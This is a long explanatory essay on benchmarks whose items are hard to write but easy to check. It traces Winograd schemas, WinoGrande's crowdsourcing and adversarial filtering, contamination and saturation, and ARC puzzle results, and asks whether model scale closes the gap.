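# Test sets that are hard to write and easy to check: how long they last, why training data for them is scarce, and whether scale closes the gap

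## What it means for a test to be hard to write and easy to check

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring answers, that people use to compare AI systems with each other and sometimes with humans. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the components as "curated datasets, specific tasks, and predefined success metrics". An item is one question, puzzle or task, together with its correct answer or a program that checks answers. For some benchmarks, a skilled person has to invent every item slowly, but almost anyone can confirm in a minute or so that the finished item works.

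*I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) contains a good example. A language model must complete "The penultimate word in this sentence is" with either "is" or "sentence". The correct ending is "is".

Anyone who knows that "penultimate" means second to last can check this by looking. Ending the sentence with "is" makes it true, although the resulting "is is" looks like a typing error. The word "sentence" is a tempting answer because it is second to last among the seven words of the unfinished sentence. But adding it as an eighth word makes "is" second to last, so the claim is false.

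Writing an item is harder. Each one needs a beginning and two endings of equal length. One ending must be true of the completed sentence but false of the fragment, and the other must be true of the fragment but false of the completed sentence. Most ideas fail that requirement. For example, "The first word in this sentence is" doesn't work, because the answer "The" is correct both before and after it is added. A writer who finds a working trick can make some variants of it. Changing "penultimate" to "third-last" makes "sentence" the right ending and "this" the wrong one, but a test full of variants on the same trick would measure very little. The four experts who wrote the dataset had instructions to be as creative as possible, and they produced 208 examples.

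Thrush and colleagues argued that sentences that take so long to write are probably rare in the text models learn from. People have almost surely seen even fewer of them and do well anyway, so they concluded that the models have the wrong biases, or leanings about what to pick up from their data. They left open whether larger models would change that. The question is harder to settle than it looks, because "easy to check" can mean two different things and larger models tend to have other improvements as well.

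### Writing against checking, solving against grading

A test is "hard to create, easy to verify" if writing an item is harder for its makers than confirming that the item is sound, meaning that the stated answer is right and no rival answer is. AVerification can also be compared with the test taker's work, by asking how long it takes to find an answer and how long it takes to grade one. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses "asymmetry of verification" for tasks where grading is much easier than finding the answer. Many tasks have one of these properties without the other, though people confuse the two because both involve an easy check.

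Winograd schemas are hard to write and easy to check, but they have little asymmetry of verification. A native speaker solves one at once, so checking an answer saves a person no work. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed these short reading puzzles in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* as an alternative to the Turing test. In one, a trophy won't go into a brown suitcase "because it's too big", and the reader is asked which of the two objects is meant. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque and colleagues called finding good sentences the "most problematic aspect" of their proposal.

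In *Failed examples of Winograd Schemas*, Davis lists drafts that went wrong. One began with scientists who study deep-water fish that "were not known" until recently. He needed a second word that would make "they" refer to the scientists, but never found one that fitted. Another said that a flower pot had been taken out to the garage and that "it" was full of dirt in one version and tools in the other. It was in the published collection until several readers said the tools version was confusing. Checking the sentence took each reader almost no effort, but the author could not do this check for himself.

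Ordinary sudoku puzzles, by contrast, are easy both to write and to check. *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*, an essay on a short solving program, gives the full test for a correct solution: every row, column and box must hold the digits 1 to 9. There are 27 of these units, so a person can check a finished grid in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. Programs can generate new puzzles with almost no effort. One experiment in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) used 400,000 training puzzles from a public collection, nearly two thousand times the number of sentences in Thrush and colleagues' dataset. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 100 programs that generate and check exercises in arithmetic, logic, games and other fields, and they describe the supply as "virtually infinite training data".

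Some puzzles have both properties, or nearly. Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025), in *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, built a benchmark from the weekly challenges of a long-running American radio programme. One challenge is to name a seven-letter food that becomes two words with the same meaning when its first letter is moved to fifth place. Listeners may search for days, but once told that the answer is "brisket", which gives "risk" and "bet", they can confirm it in seconds. Confirming that no other food works takes longer. Wu and colleagues discarded challenges with many valid answers, including one that had drawn 1,500 correct solutions, so even here some of the checking takes effort.

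Hand-made sudoku variants, with extra rules that the setter invents, are a similar case. Seely, Imajuku and colleagues (2025) report in *Sudoku-Bench* that a typical variant takes two expert solvers with a popular video channel about an hour to solve. They also report that users of a single puzzle site had contributed more than 27,000 variants by May 2025. Puzzles that are hard to create can therefore still number in the tens of thousands if enough people enjoy making them, though a sudoku program can generate far more puzzles in an afternoon.

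A long sum is neither hard to write nor easy to check. A program can generate one instantly, and Wei points out that checking the total of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them. A teacher can set an essay subject in one line, but checking every statement in the essay may take longer than writing it did.

All of this assumes that the grader has no answer key. With a key, the 900-digit sum is trivial to grade too. *Rethinking Verifiability* makes the same point about competition mathematics, where a program can immediately compare a final answer with the official one, but verifying an answer without the official one is almost as hard as solving the problem. A grader can check a sudoku grid using only the puzzle and its rules, but most exam questions are easy to grade only because someone has already worked out the answers.

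### Why a test is affordable and a training set is not

An invented example shows the effect on supply. Suppose a writer earns $60 an hour and needs 30 minutes per item, while a checker earns $15 an hour (the rate Thrush and colleagues aimed to pay theirs) and needs one minute. Each item then costs $30 to write and $0.25 to check. A test of 200 items costs $6,000 to write. A training set of 100,000 items costs $3 million to write and takes 50,000 hours of skilled work, or 25 people for a year. Checking the whole training set adds only $25,000.

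Two hundred items can be enough for a test because a test only has to sample a skill. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 200 items and a score of 50%, this is 3.5 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies within about 7 points either way. A test of this size can easily distinguish a guesser at 50% from a person at 90%, but not a model that scores 60% from one that scores 62%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. Training a neural network usually takes many more examples, because the network has to learn the skill from them.

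The assumed $30 is low by the standards of professional examiners. *Automated Item Generation*, on medical exams, cites an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 per item. *Ten tips to harnessing generative AI for high-quality MCQS in medical education* puts the time for one good multiple-choice question at around 24 hours, or $1,440 at $60 an hour. These estimates cover review as well as writing. At $1,500 an item, the 200-item test would cost $300,000 and the training set $150 million.

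Still, $3 million is not much for a large AI company, so price alone cannot explain a shortage. Part of the explanation is that skilled question-writers are scarce. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that ten thousand ordinary question-writers cannot replace a hundred outstanding ones, because ordinary writers mostly produce easy and middling items. Their evidence is pay data from micro1, a company that supplies expert workers to AI developers. The premium over workers' usual hourly pay was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that rare judgment costs more, but it does not show that hiring more people fails to produce hard items.

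The rest of the explanation lies in where training text comes from. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. People wrote that text for their own purposes. Programmers often need to flatten a nested list, for instance, so code that does this is common on the web, and a benchmark problem that requires it resembles text the model has trained on. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched part of the training data of an open model, Olmo 3. For every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, they found at least one training example equivalent in content. By contrast, hardly anyone has a practical reason to write "The penultimate word in this sentence is is". Thrush and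 colleagues did not search a training set for such sentences, so their claim that these are scarce is an inference, though a reasonable one.

### What a score can tell

Equivalent training examples of this sort are one form of contamination, which is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, or within its reach during the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Web scrapers copy the benchmark's own files, blog posts discuss the solutions, and developers sometimes add test items on purpose to raise a score. Filters that look for matching strings miss most rewordings. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried standard filters on the equivalents they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. A small handmade test is especially vulnerable because one leak can spoil the whole test, and replacing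 it takes as much work as writing the original. Thrush and colleagues encrypted their files and published the decryption script beside them, which stops scrapers but still lets people read the test.

Saturation ends a test's usefulness in a different way. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and are close to the ceiling. They also built a numerical index of saturation. Five models scoring between 95% and 97% on a 200-item test would meet both conditions. If the five scored between 12% and 14%, Akhtar and colleagues would call that stagnation, and a better kind of model may yet spread the scores out again. A model can also match human performance on a test without the test being saturated. If people score 90% and the leading models score 90%, 80% and 65%, the test still ranks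 the models.

A claim of "human level" performance needs a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving people the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI system, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. These details affect what a score means. For example, the people tested for Thrush and colleagues' baseline could search the web, and they had to pass a qualifying test, which makes them a more select group than people in general. The radio puzzles have no such baseline. One drew 500 correct answers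 from an audience of perhaps three million, but nobody knows how many listeners tried.

### What counts as scale

Thrush and colleagues asked only about scale, meaning more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more data and more computation in pretraining, with everything else unchanged. Three other changes can raise a score just as well.

Test-time computation is the work a model does while answering, such as a long chain of reasoning or many attempts at the same problem. Tools include web search and the ability to run code. A model that can run code can count words with a program, and it could also write a sudoku solver, since the sudoku essay fits the main idea of one into about a page. The harness, the software around a model during a test, determines which tools the model has and what information it retains. Burnell and colleagues compare the harness's effect to that of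 giving a person a calculator, which raises their score, though it is debatable whether it makes them more intelligent.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task, a verifier (a program or an answer key) accepts or rejects the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to accepted answers. Nobody has to write out a worked solution, which is why Wei expects AI to solve whatever is solvable and easy to verify. But the method still needs questions. New sudoku puzzles are free, but with sentences about themselves, each new question costs the assumed $30, even if a program can grade the reply quickly. An asymmetry of verification therefore does not by itself make up for items that are hard to create.

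Wu and colleagues' results for models from around early 2025 show why these causes should be considered separately. On the radio puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 18% when it answered directly and 45% when it reasoned at length first. Size cannot explain this gain, because the model was the same both times. DeepSeek's V3 solved 11%, and R1, a reasoning model derived from V3, solved 36%, a gain that reflects the combined effect of further training and longer reasoning. GPT-4.5, which does not reason before answering, solved 30%. OpenAI had hinted that it was much larger than the others, so its score may well reflect scale, but the hint is weak evidence for this, particularly because the training data are also secret.

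The definition of scale is less clear for data. Adding another billion web pages counts as scale, but buying a hundred thousand made-to-order sentences in the style of "The penultimate word in this sentence is" does not, because buying them removes the scarcity that larger models were supposed to overcome.

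## 2011 to 2021: Winograd schemas and the attempts to produce them in bulk

The Winograd Schema Challenge takes its name from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis on programs that understand English: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing AI systems on sentence pairs like this one and supplied eighteen.

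Grammar doesn't settle who "they" are in either version. The reader has to know that a council might refuse a permit because it fears a riot or because the applicants are calling for one. Levesque and colleagues expected a program would need the same sort of background knowledge, and they hoped the challenge would encourage research on how to represent it.

Because the sentences come in pairs, a program that relies on a clue that stays the same when the key word changes will do no better than chance on average. For example, a program that always picks the noun closest to the pronoun is right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other. A test includes only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so the program scores 50% on average. Winoground, a later test with pictures and captions, is based on this design.

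People must find both sentences obvious, and a program must not be able to answer them from word statistics. Many drafts fail. In one example from Levesque and colleagues, women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or, in the other version, carcinogenic. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. In another draft, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast or, in the other version, so slow. Both vehicles can go fast, but "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck fixes this.

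Other drafts are too hard for people. "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner" clearly makes Bill the winner. The writer needs another word that makes Frank the winner, but "pleased" fails because Frank might be pleased for Bill. In the repaired version, Frank feels "vindicated" or "crushed" when his longtime rival Bill reveals that he was the winner. This version works, though Levesque and colleagues worried that its vocabulary had become too rich.

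### Three an hour

Ernest Davis wrote most of the published schemas in the summer of 2010. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that he worked an hour a day for a month and reliably produced three schemas an hour, "rarely fewer, almost never more", for a total of 89. A few other people contributed, including David Bender, who wrote twenty. The public collection eventually reached 150 schemas, and the version most researchers use for testing has 273 sentences.

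Three an hour isn't very slow, and it fits Levesque and colleagues' estimate that about a hundred would take a week or two. But they wrongly assumed that writers could produce large numbers of schemas and aim them at any area of common sense they wanted to test. English has rules about pronouns that common sense can't always override. A trophy can fail to fit in a suitcase "because it is too small", where "it" means the suitcase. If the reason is changed to "because the trophy is an awkward shape and it is too small", "it" means the trophy, and the sentence stops making sense. A writer therefore can't just pick a fact and build a schema around it.

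Winograd schemas were also harder to check than expected. Any reader can confirm that an answer is right, but can't easily see whether word statistics would give it away. According to Kocijan and colleagues, the annotators for *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) marked 37 of the 273 sentences as answerable from word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees. Experts had written and published these sentences without noticing the problem.

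People do well but not perfectly on the schemas. Bender measured 92.1% accuracy on 143 of them in 2015, and crowd workers scored 96.5% in a later test. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) describes a trial of 89 unpublished schemas and 108 other pronoun problems for the only contest ever held. The 21 people tested gave the intended answer 91% of the time. The organisers then kept 60 problems of each kind on which people reliably agreed.

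The contest, held at an AI conference in 2016, offered $25,000 for a system that scored at least 90% in both rounds and came within 5% of human performance. The first round used the 60 other problems, mostly sentences from existing books and articles with no matching twin. The organisers split the contest this way because such sentences are easier to collect than schemas are to write. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six systems. The best scored 58.3% after the organisers corrected a punctuation fault in the input files. With 60 questions the standard error is about 6 points, so even this score is hard to tell from coin-flipping. No system qualified for the second round, so its Winograd schemas went unused.

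### WinoGrande: forty thousand sentences from a crowd

Several groups tried to get more schemas from less expert writers. In 2012, thirty undergraduates wrote a set of 1,886 easier sentences known as DPR. A crowdsourcing project called WinoFlexi collected 165 candidate schemas, of which Kocijan and colleagues judged 84 to be distinct and valid. A program called Winventor suggested sentences from Wikipedia for human editors to adapt. Experts using it wrote ten pronoun problems in 20 minutes, compared with seven without it.

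Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) made by far the largest attempt, *WinoGrande*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 40 cents per pair of sentences. Each worker had to use a word from a random WikiHow article, which kept people from repeating the same pair. The two sentences had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70% of their words, with a blank in place of the pronoun. The workers wrote 77,000 sentences, or about 38,000 pairs, which would have taken Davis 35 years at three pairs a day.

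Three other workers then checked each sentence, for 3 cents per worker. A sentence passed if most of them chose the intended answer, they agreed that it was unambiguous, and the words near the blank didn't give the answer away. About 53,000 passed. At the stated rates, the writing and checking cost about $22,000 before fees.

Sakaguchi and colleagues then applied AFLite, a form of adversarial filtering, which uses a model to remove items that are easy for it. They used 6,000 of the valid sentences to fine-tune a language model called RoBERTa, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. They then discarded those sentences and used the tuned model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text.

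They then trained 64 simple classifiers, each on 10,000 randomly chosen embeddings, to predict which option was correct, and tested each classifier on the sentences it hadn't trained on. A sentence's score was the share of these predictions that were right. Each round removed the highest-scoring sentences, up to 500, from those that scored at least 75%, and the process stopped when fewer than 500 qualified. After about 70 rounds, 12,282 sentences remained, about a quarter of those that entered the filter and 16% of those the workers had written.

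The filter removed a pair of sentences about a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A program only has to match the pleasant word with the pleasant activity. The filter kept a pair in which Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had "less" time to get ready for school in one version and "more" in the other.

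People scored 94.0% on the final test, based on the majority answer of three workers. RoBERTa scored 79.1% and BERT, an older model that RoBERTa improves on, scored 64.9%. Both had trained on 40,938 sentences, because Sakaguchi and colleagues put most of the filtered-out sentences back into the training set. With only the 9,248 training sentences that had survived the filter, both models scored at chance, whereas RoBERTa reached 74.7% with 10,234 sentences from the unfiltered set. The filter was supposed to have removed shortcuts from the test, so the "easy" sentences must have taught the model more than those shortcuts to help it on the hard ones.

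### Hard in general, or hard for RoBERTa?

AFLite cannot distinguish a shortcut from a skill. Its embeddings come from a model already trained on the task, so a simple classifier may succeed because RoBERTa has interpreted the sentence correctly. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial filtering because it can remove from a test whole skills that the filtering model already has. They also note that a new model can beat the old one just by making different mistakes, since the test contains few items that would reveal those mistakes.

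Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a version of AFLite on four other language datasets, using 18 models in turn as the filter. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one dataset where most models had scored 80% to 90%, no model scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest one. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model usually fell several places when it was the filter. On the two datasets where the researchers could measure disagreement among human annotators, the annotators disagreed more on the items that survived filtering.

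The 15-point gap between people and RoBERTa on WinoGrande is probably inflated, because RoBERTa was used to filter the sentences. But BERT did even worse, so the sentences weren't hard only for RoBERTa. Human disagreement looks like a smaller problem here, since people scored 94% and the sentences were checked before filtering.

Quality is a bigger worry, because many of the pronoun sentences the crowd wrote weren't Winograd schemas. Sakaguchi and colleagues had stated that a third of the filtered sentences had lost their twin, but Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% had. A sentence without its twin has no protection against tricks. Some sentences were also plainly bad. One gave away its answer by saying that a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square".

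### How the original set fell

The early systems mostly combined web searches or databases of facts with hand-written rules. The first to beat chance on the full set of 273 sentences scored 57.1% in 2018. That same year, Trinh and Le used a much simpler method. They replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and used a language model to calculate which version was more probable. This method scored 63.7%, and GPT-2 raised the figure to 70.7% the next year.

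*A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) describes the next advance, which was to fine-tune BERT on DPR and on a large synthetic set called MaskedWiki. Sakaguchi and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of RoBERTa. The copy trained on DPR scored 83.1%, and the copy trained on WinoGrande scored above 90%. GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, came close in 2020 without fine-tuning.

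| Model | Fine-tuning data | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's model (2018) | none | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 (2019) | none | 70.7% |
| BERT (2019) | DPR and MaskedWiki | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | DPR | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | none | 88.3% |

WinoGrande lasted only a little longer. Sakaguchi and colleagues had estimated from RoBERTa's learning curve that the models of that time would need more than 118,000 training sentences to match people. By 2021 a system called UNICORN had reached 91.3% without that many. It used a larger model, T5, fine-tuned on WinoGrande and other common-sense tests.

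### Did the winners have common sense?

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to grade, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They had reason to hope it was, because Kocijan had worked on the BERT system, and Davis and Morgenstern had proposed the challenge with Levesque. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the correct explanation for the choice, and they also gave nonsensical answers to simple questions about everyday objects.

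The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in a February 2011 email, predicting that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" aimed at one narrow kind of sentence. Kocijan and colleagues admit that he was right. They had assumed that machines would need common sense to resolve these pronouns, as people do. They had also decided against asking for explanations, because nobody knew how to grade them objectively. That kept the test easy to check but contributed to its weakness.

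Their case is convincing for the models of 2019 to 2022. It shows that a model could score high on the schemas without having much common sense. But it rests on what those models got wrong elsewhere, so it can't show that later models lack common sense.

### Bigger models, new sentences or bad schemas?

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, investigated where the gains came from. They first looked for flaws in the schemas by deleting the two nouns from each sentence, leaving text like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", while still offering the nouns as options. A person could only guess between them. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande, scored 60.7% on this test and 64.9% when given only the part of the sentence around the pronoun. If it guessed whenever it had no clue, it had a usable clue in between a fifth and a third of the sentences. It may also have memorised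 famous examples such as the trophy sentence.

That's a real flaw, but it isn't enough to explain a score of 90%. The word associations that Trichelair and colleagues found don't explain it either, since dropping the sentences that contain them lowered RoBERTa's score only from 89.7% to 89.5%.

Elazar and colleagues also gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the chance score to 25%. RoBERTa's score dropped from 89.7% to 79.4%. It got 28 of 272 sentences wrong and failed 28 of 136 pairs, so every failed pair contained exactly one error. In each of those pairs, it had chosen the same noun both times, as if the key word hadn't changed. The pairs were designed to catch this mistake, which can't be seen when sentences are scored one at a time.

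Fine-tuning RoBERTa on WinoGrande instead of DPR raised its score on the original set by 7 points. Elazar and colleagues argue that most of the progress came from fine-tuning. They tested models without it by replacing the pronoun with the correct noun and asking which of the two key words belonged in the sentence. On WinoGrande, every model scored below chance, which is 25% of pairs. But AFLite had selected those sentences because they were hard for RoBERTa. On the original schemas, the best model, ALBERT, got 57.6% of pairs right, more than twice the chance score.

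Better pretraining helped at least as much. When both were fine-tuned on DPR, BERT scored 72.2% and RoBERTa 83.1%. The main difference was that RoBERTa was pretrained longer and on more text, though some of its methods also changed. GPT-3 is stronger evidence. It was much larger and had no fine-tuning, yet it came within 2 points of RoBERTa fine-tuned on some forty thousand WinoGrande sentences. The gap was also small on WinoGrande's own test, where GPT-3 scored 77.7% and the fine-tuned RoBERTa 79.1%.

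Some of GPT-3's success may be due to contamination, since the schemas had been on the web for years. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, reports that an overlap check flagged 45% of the Winograd items, but that the score was only 2.6% lower on the rest. The check looked for long runs of matching words, a method that can miss near-copies. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) points to research on images in which near-copies had a significant effect. Still, leaked answers are unlikely to account for most of GPT-3's 18-point lead over GPT-2.

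Later WinoGrande scores also rose with model size. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 69.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 80.2% for the largest, which has ten times as many parameters. GPT-4 reached 87.5% with a few examples in its prompt, but this was still below UNICORN's 2021 score, so fine-tuning on tens of thousands of similar sentences still gave better results for some time.

Good Winograd schemas were still rare in 2022, when Kocijan and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a way to produce them in large numbers. Their scarcity didn't protect the test, because a model could learn the skill from other material. Rough crowdsourced sentences were good enough for training, even though many would have made poor test items. Ordinary text was useful too. Matched pairs hardly ever appear in novels or newspapers, but single sentences with ambiguous pronouns are common. When a writer follows "it"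 or "they" with words that make sense for only one of the preceding nouns, a model learning to predict the text gets some practice at the same problem.

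## 2019 to mid-2024: ARC puzzles and the limits of larger models

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published it in November 2019 and later renamed it ARC-AGI-1. Unlike Winograd schemas, these were meant to be puzzles that no training material would prepare a model for.

Each puzzle, or task, has a few demonstrations, usually about three. Each demonstration pairs an input grid with the output grid that an unstated rule makes from it. The solver must then draw the output for a new input grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

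geometor's *004 • History*, a log of a language model's attempts at ARC, sets out one task in numbers. The first input is a 9-by-9 grid that is blank except for one red cell and one blue cell. In the output, four yellow cells touch the corners of the red cell, and four orange cells touch the sides of the blue one. Given a new grid with red and blue cells in other places, the solver has to draw the same patterns around them. One demonstration isn't enough to be sure of this rule. The red cell is also higher up than the blue one, so the pattern could depend on position instead of colour.

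An answer counts only if the grid is the right size and every cell is correct. A program can check this instantly against the stored answer, and a random guess will almost never be right, since there are 10⁸¹ ways to fill a 9-by-9 grid. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, contrast this with Bongard problems, puzzles from the 1960s in which the solver has to say what distinguishes two groups of shapes, and somebody has to judge whether the description is right. An ARC solver only has to apply the rule, but a wrong rule can sometimes produce the right grid. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore tests whether models with high scores can reuse the rules they infer in closely related cases.

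ARC has 400 public training tasks and 400 harder public evaluation tasks, all with published answers. Contests use another 100 tasks that remain private. In mid-2024 the contest organisers, ARC Prize, added a "semi-private" set of 100 for commercial models. Testing these models means sending the tasks to the companies that run them, so the tasks could leak.

### Why Chollet wanted training data to be useless

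*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two systems reach the same skill after the same amount of experience, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent. A high score on a familiar task is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise the score by building in knowledge or adding training data.

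His extreme example is a program with a table that pairs situations with good responses. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar situation in the table and uses its response. With unlimited training data, this program could master any video game, but it would have learned nothing useful for a different game. He also cites OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players at Dota 2. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

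Chollet concludes that a test of intelligence should be a game "for which it is not possible to practice in advance". This is why most ARC tasks are handmade and each has its own rule. If one program had generated them all, a developer could work out how that program worked and solve every task. Developers also can't write solutions in advance for rules they haven't seen. But writing tasks by hand is slow, and Chollet worried that even 1,000 might overlap too much.

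He also tried to limit the knowledge a solver needs. The tasks rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. It includes the ideas that objects persist, that agents have goals and that small quantities can be counted, along with simple geometry such as symmetry. No task requires language or facts about the world.

The ARC score, however, is just the share of tasks solved, so it doesn't measure efficiency directly. A model gets the same credit whether it has trained on a thousand similar puzzles or a billion. The score fits Chollet's definition only as long as the tasks are unlike anything in the training data. He also acknowledged that he hadn't shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else. He compared his hopes for the test to those of Allen Newell, who had expected in the 1970s that work on chess programs would explain much more of human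 thought than it did.

### How well people do

Chollet's first evidence that people could solve the tasks came from three people with high IQs. Each task was solved by at least one of them. Two people later tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. These results show that the tasks are solvable, but not how well an ordinary person would do.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public tasks. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and were paid $10 each. Most got five random tasks, with three attempts at each. The average score was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks, where people were right on the first attempt only 47.8% of the time.

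About a quarter of the people in the evaluation group dropped out early. The average would have been 55.9% if they had failed every task they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. About ten people tried each of the 800 tasks, and at least one of them solved it in 790 cases. ARC is therefore easy for people only in the sense that someone in a small group can nearly always find the answer. By contrast, ordinary people score above 90% on Winograd schemas.

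### From GPT-3 to GPT-4o

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC Prize 2024*, 2024) and Bober-Irizar and Banerjee report language models' scores when the models had to answer directly, without long reasoning or extra training. The table shows scores with one guess per task.

| Solver | Public evaluation tasks | Semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0% | – |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters (2023) | 0% | – |
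| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters (2023) | 1.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 1.0% | – |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.8% | – |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 9% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 21% | 14% |
| Crowd workers (2024) | 47.8% | – |

On the public ARC tasks, GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o scored 9% four years later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives the change as 0% to 5%, but the 5% is GPT-4o's score on the semi-private tasks. Even the rise to 9% is slow progress compared with WinoGrande, where GPT-3 had already scored 77.7% in 2020.

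Larger models solved more ARC tasks, but the gains were small. The LLaMA models are the best evidence on size because Meta trained them all in a similar way. With one guess per task, the smallest solved 7 of the 400 training tasks and none of the evaluation tasks. The largest, with about ten times as many parameters, solved 18 training tasks and 5 evaluation tasks. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) also reports that larger models consistently beat smaller ones on a sample of 100 tasks.

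Chollet and colleagues go further, arguing that the generality of leading AI systems was "roughly static" from 2020 to early 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21%. However, its developer, Anthropic, hasn't said how large the model is, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from scale.

The input format is another reason for caution, because people see a coloured picture while the models received rows of digits. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, found that the spacing of the digits strongly affected scores. Language models read text in chunks, and some read "8686" as two copies of "86", which hides a pattern in the single digits. This formatting had pushed some earlier scores close to zero, and it may also have contributed to GPT-3's score. When Mirchandani and colleagues kept the digits separate,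 a later version of GPT-3 solved 85 of the 800 public tasks and GPT-4 solved 77.

*LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) describes a simplified version of ARC in which each grid is a single row. GPT-4 did better on it but still failed many of the tasks, so the two-dimensional layout wasn't the only obstacle. Showing a model pictures of the grids didn't solve the problem either, as GPT-4o did best with text alone.

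The number and form of the guesses also affected the scores. When Bober-Irizar and Banerjee gave GPT-4 three guesses, using rotated and flipped copies of each task, it solved 32 evaluation tasks, up from 15. This gain, with no change to the model, is about the same as the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in the table.

The public tasks and their answers had been online since 2019, so contamination could have raised the scores, but it can't explain why they were so low. To test for memorised answers, Mirchandani and colleagues replaced the digits with random words and symbols. The GPT-3 version that had solved 85 tasks still solved 44 on average, so it hadn't simply memorised them all.

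These results come from only a few models, but later models show a similar pattern. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on a later test, reports that even the newest models of March 2026 still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they relied on pretraining alone, without extra computation while answering.

### Searching for a program

The demonstrations help a solver test a rule as well as find one. It can't check its final answer without the key, but it can apply a possible rule to the demonstration inputs and compare the results with the outputs. A computer can do this quickly enough to try an enormous number of rules.

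Johan Sokrates Wind, competing as Icecuber, won the first ARC contest in 2020 with a program that used no machine learning. He wrote 142 functions that each transform a grid. The program applied them one after another to the demonstration inputs, kept the resulting pieces and looked for combinations that matched the outputs. It solved about 20% of the private tasks. No entry based on neural networks scored above 1%.

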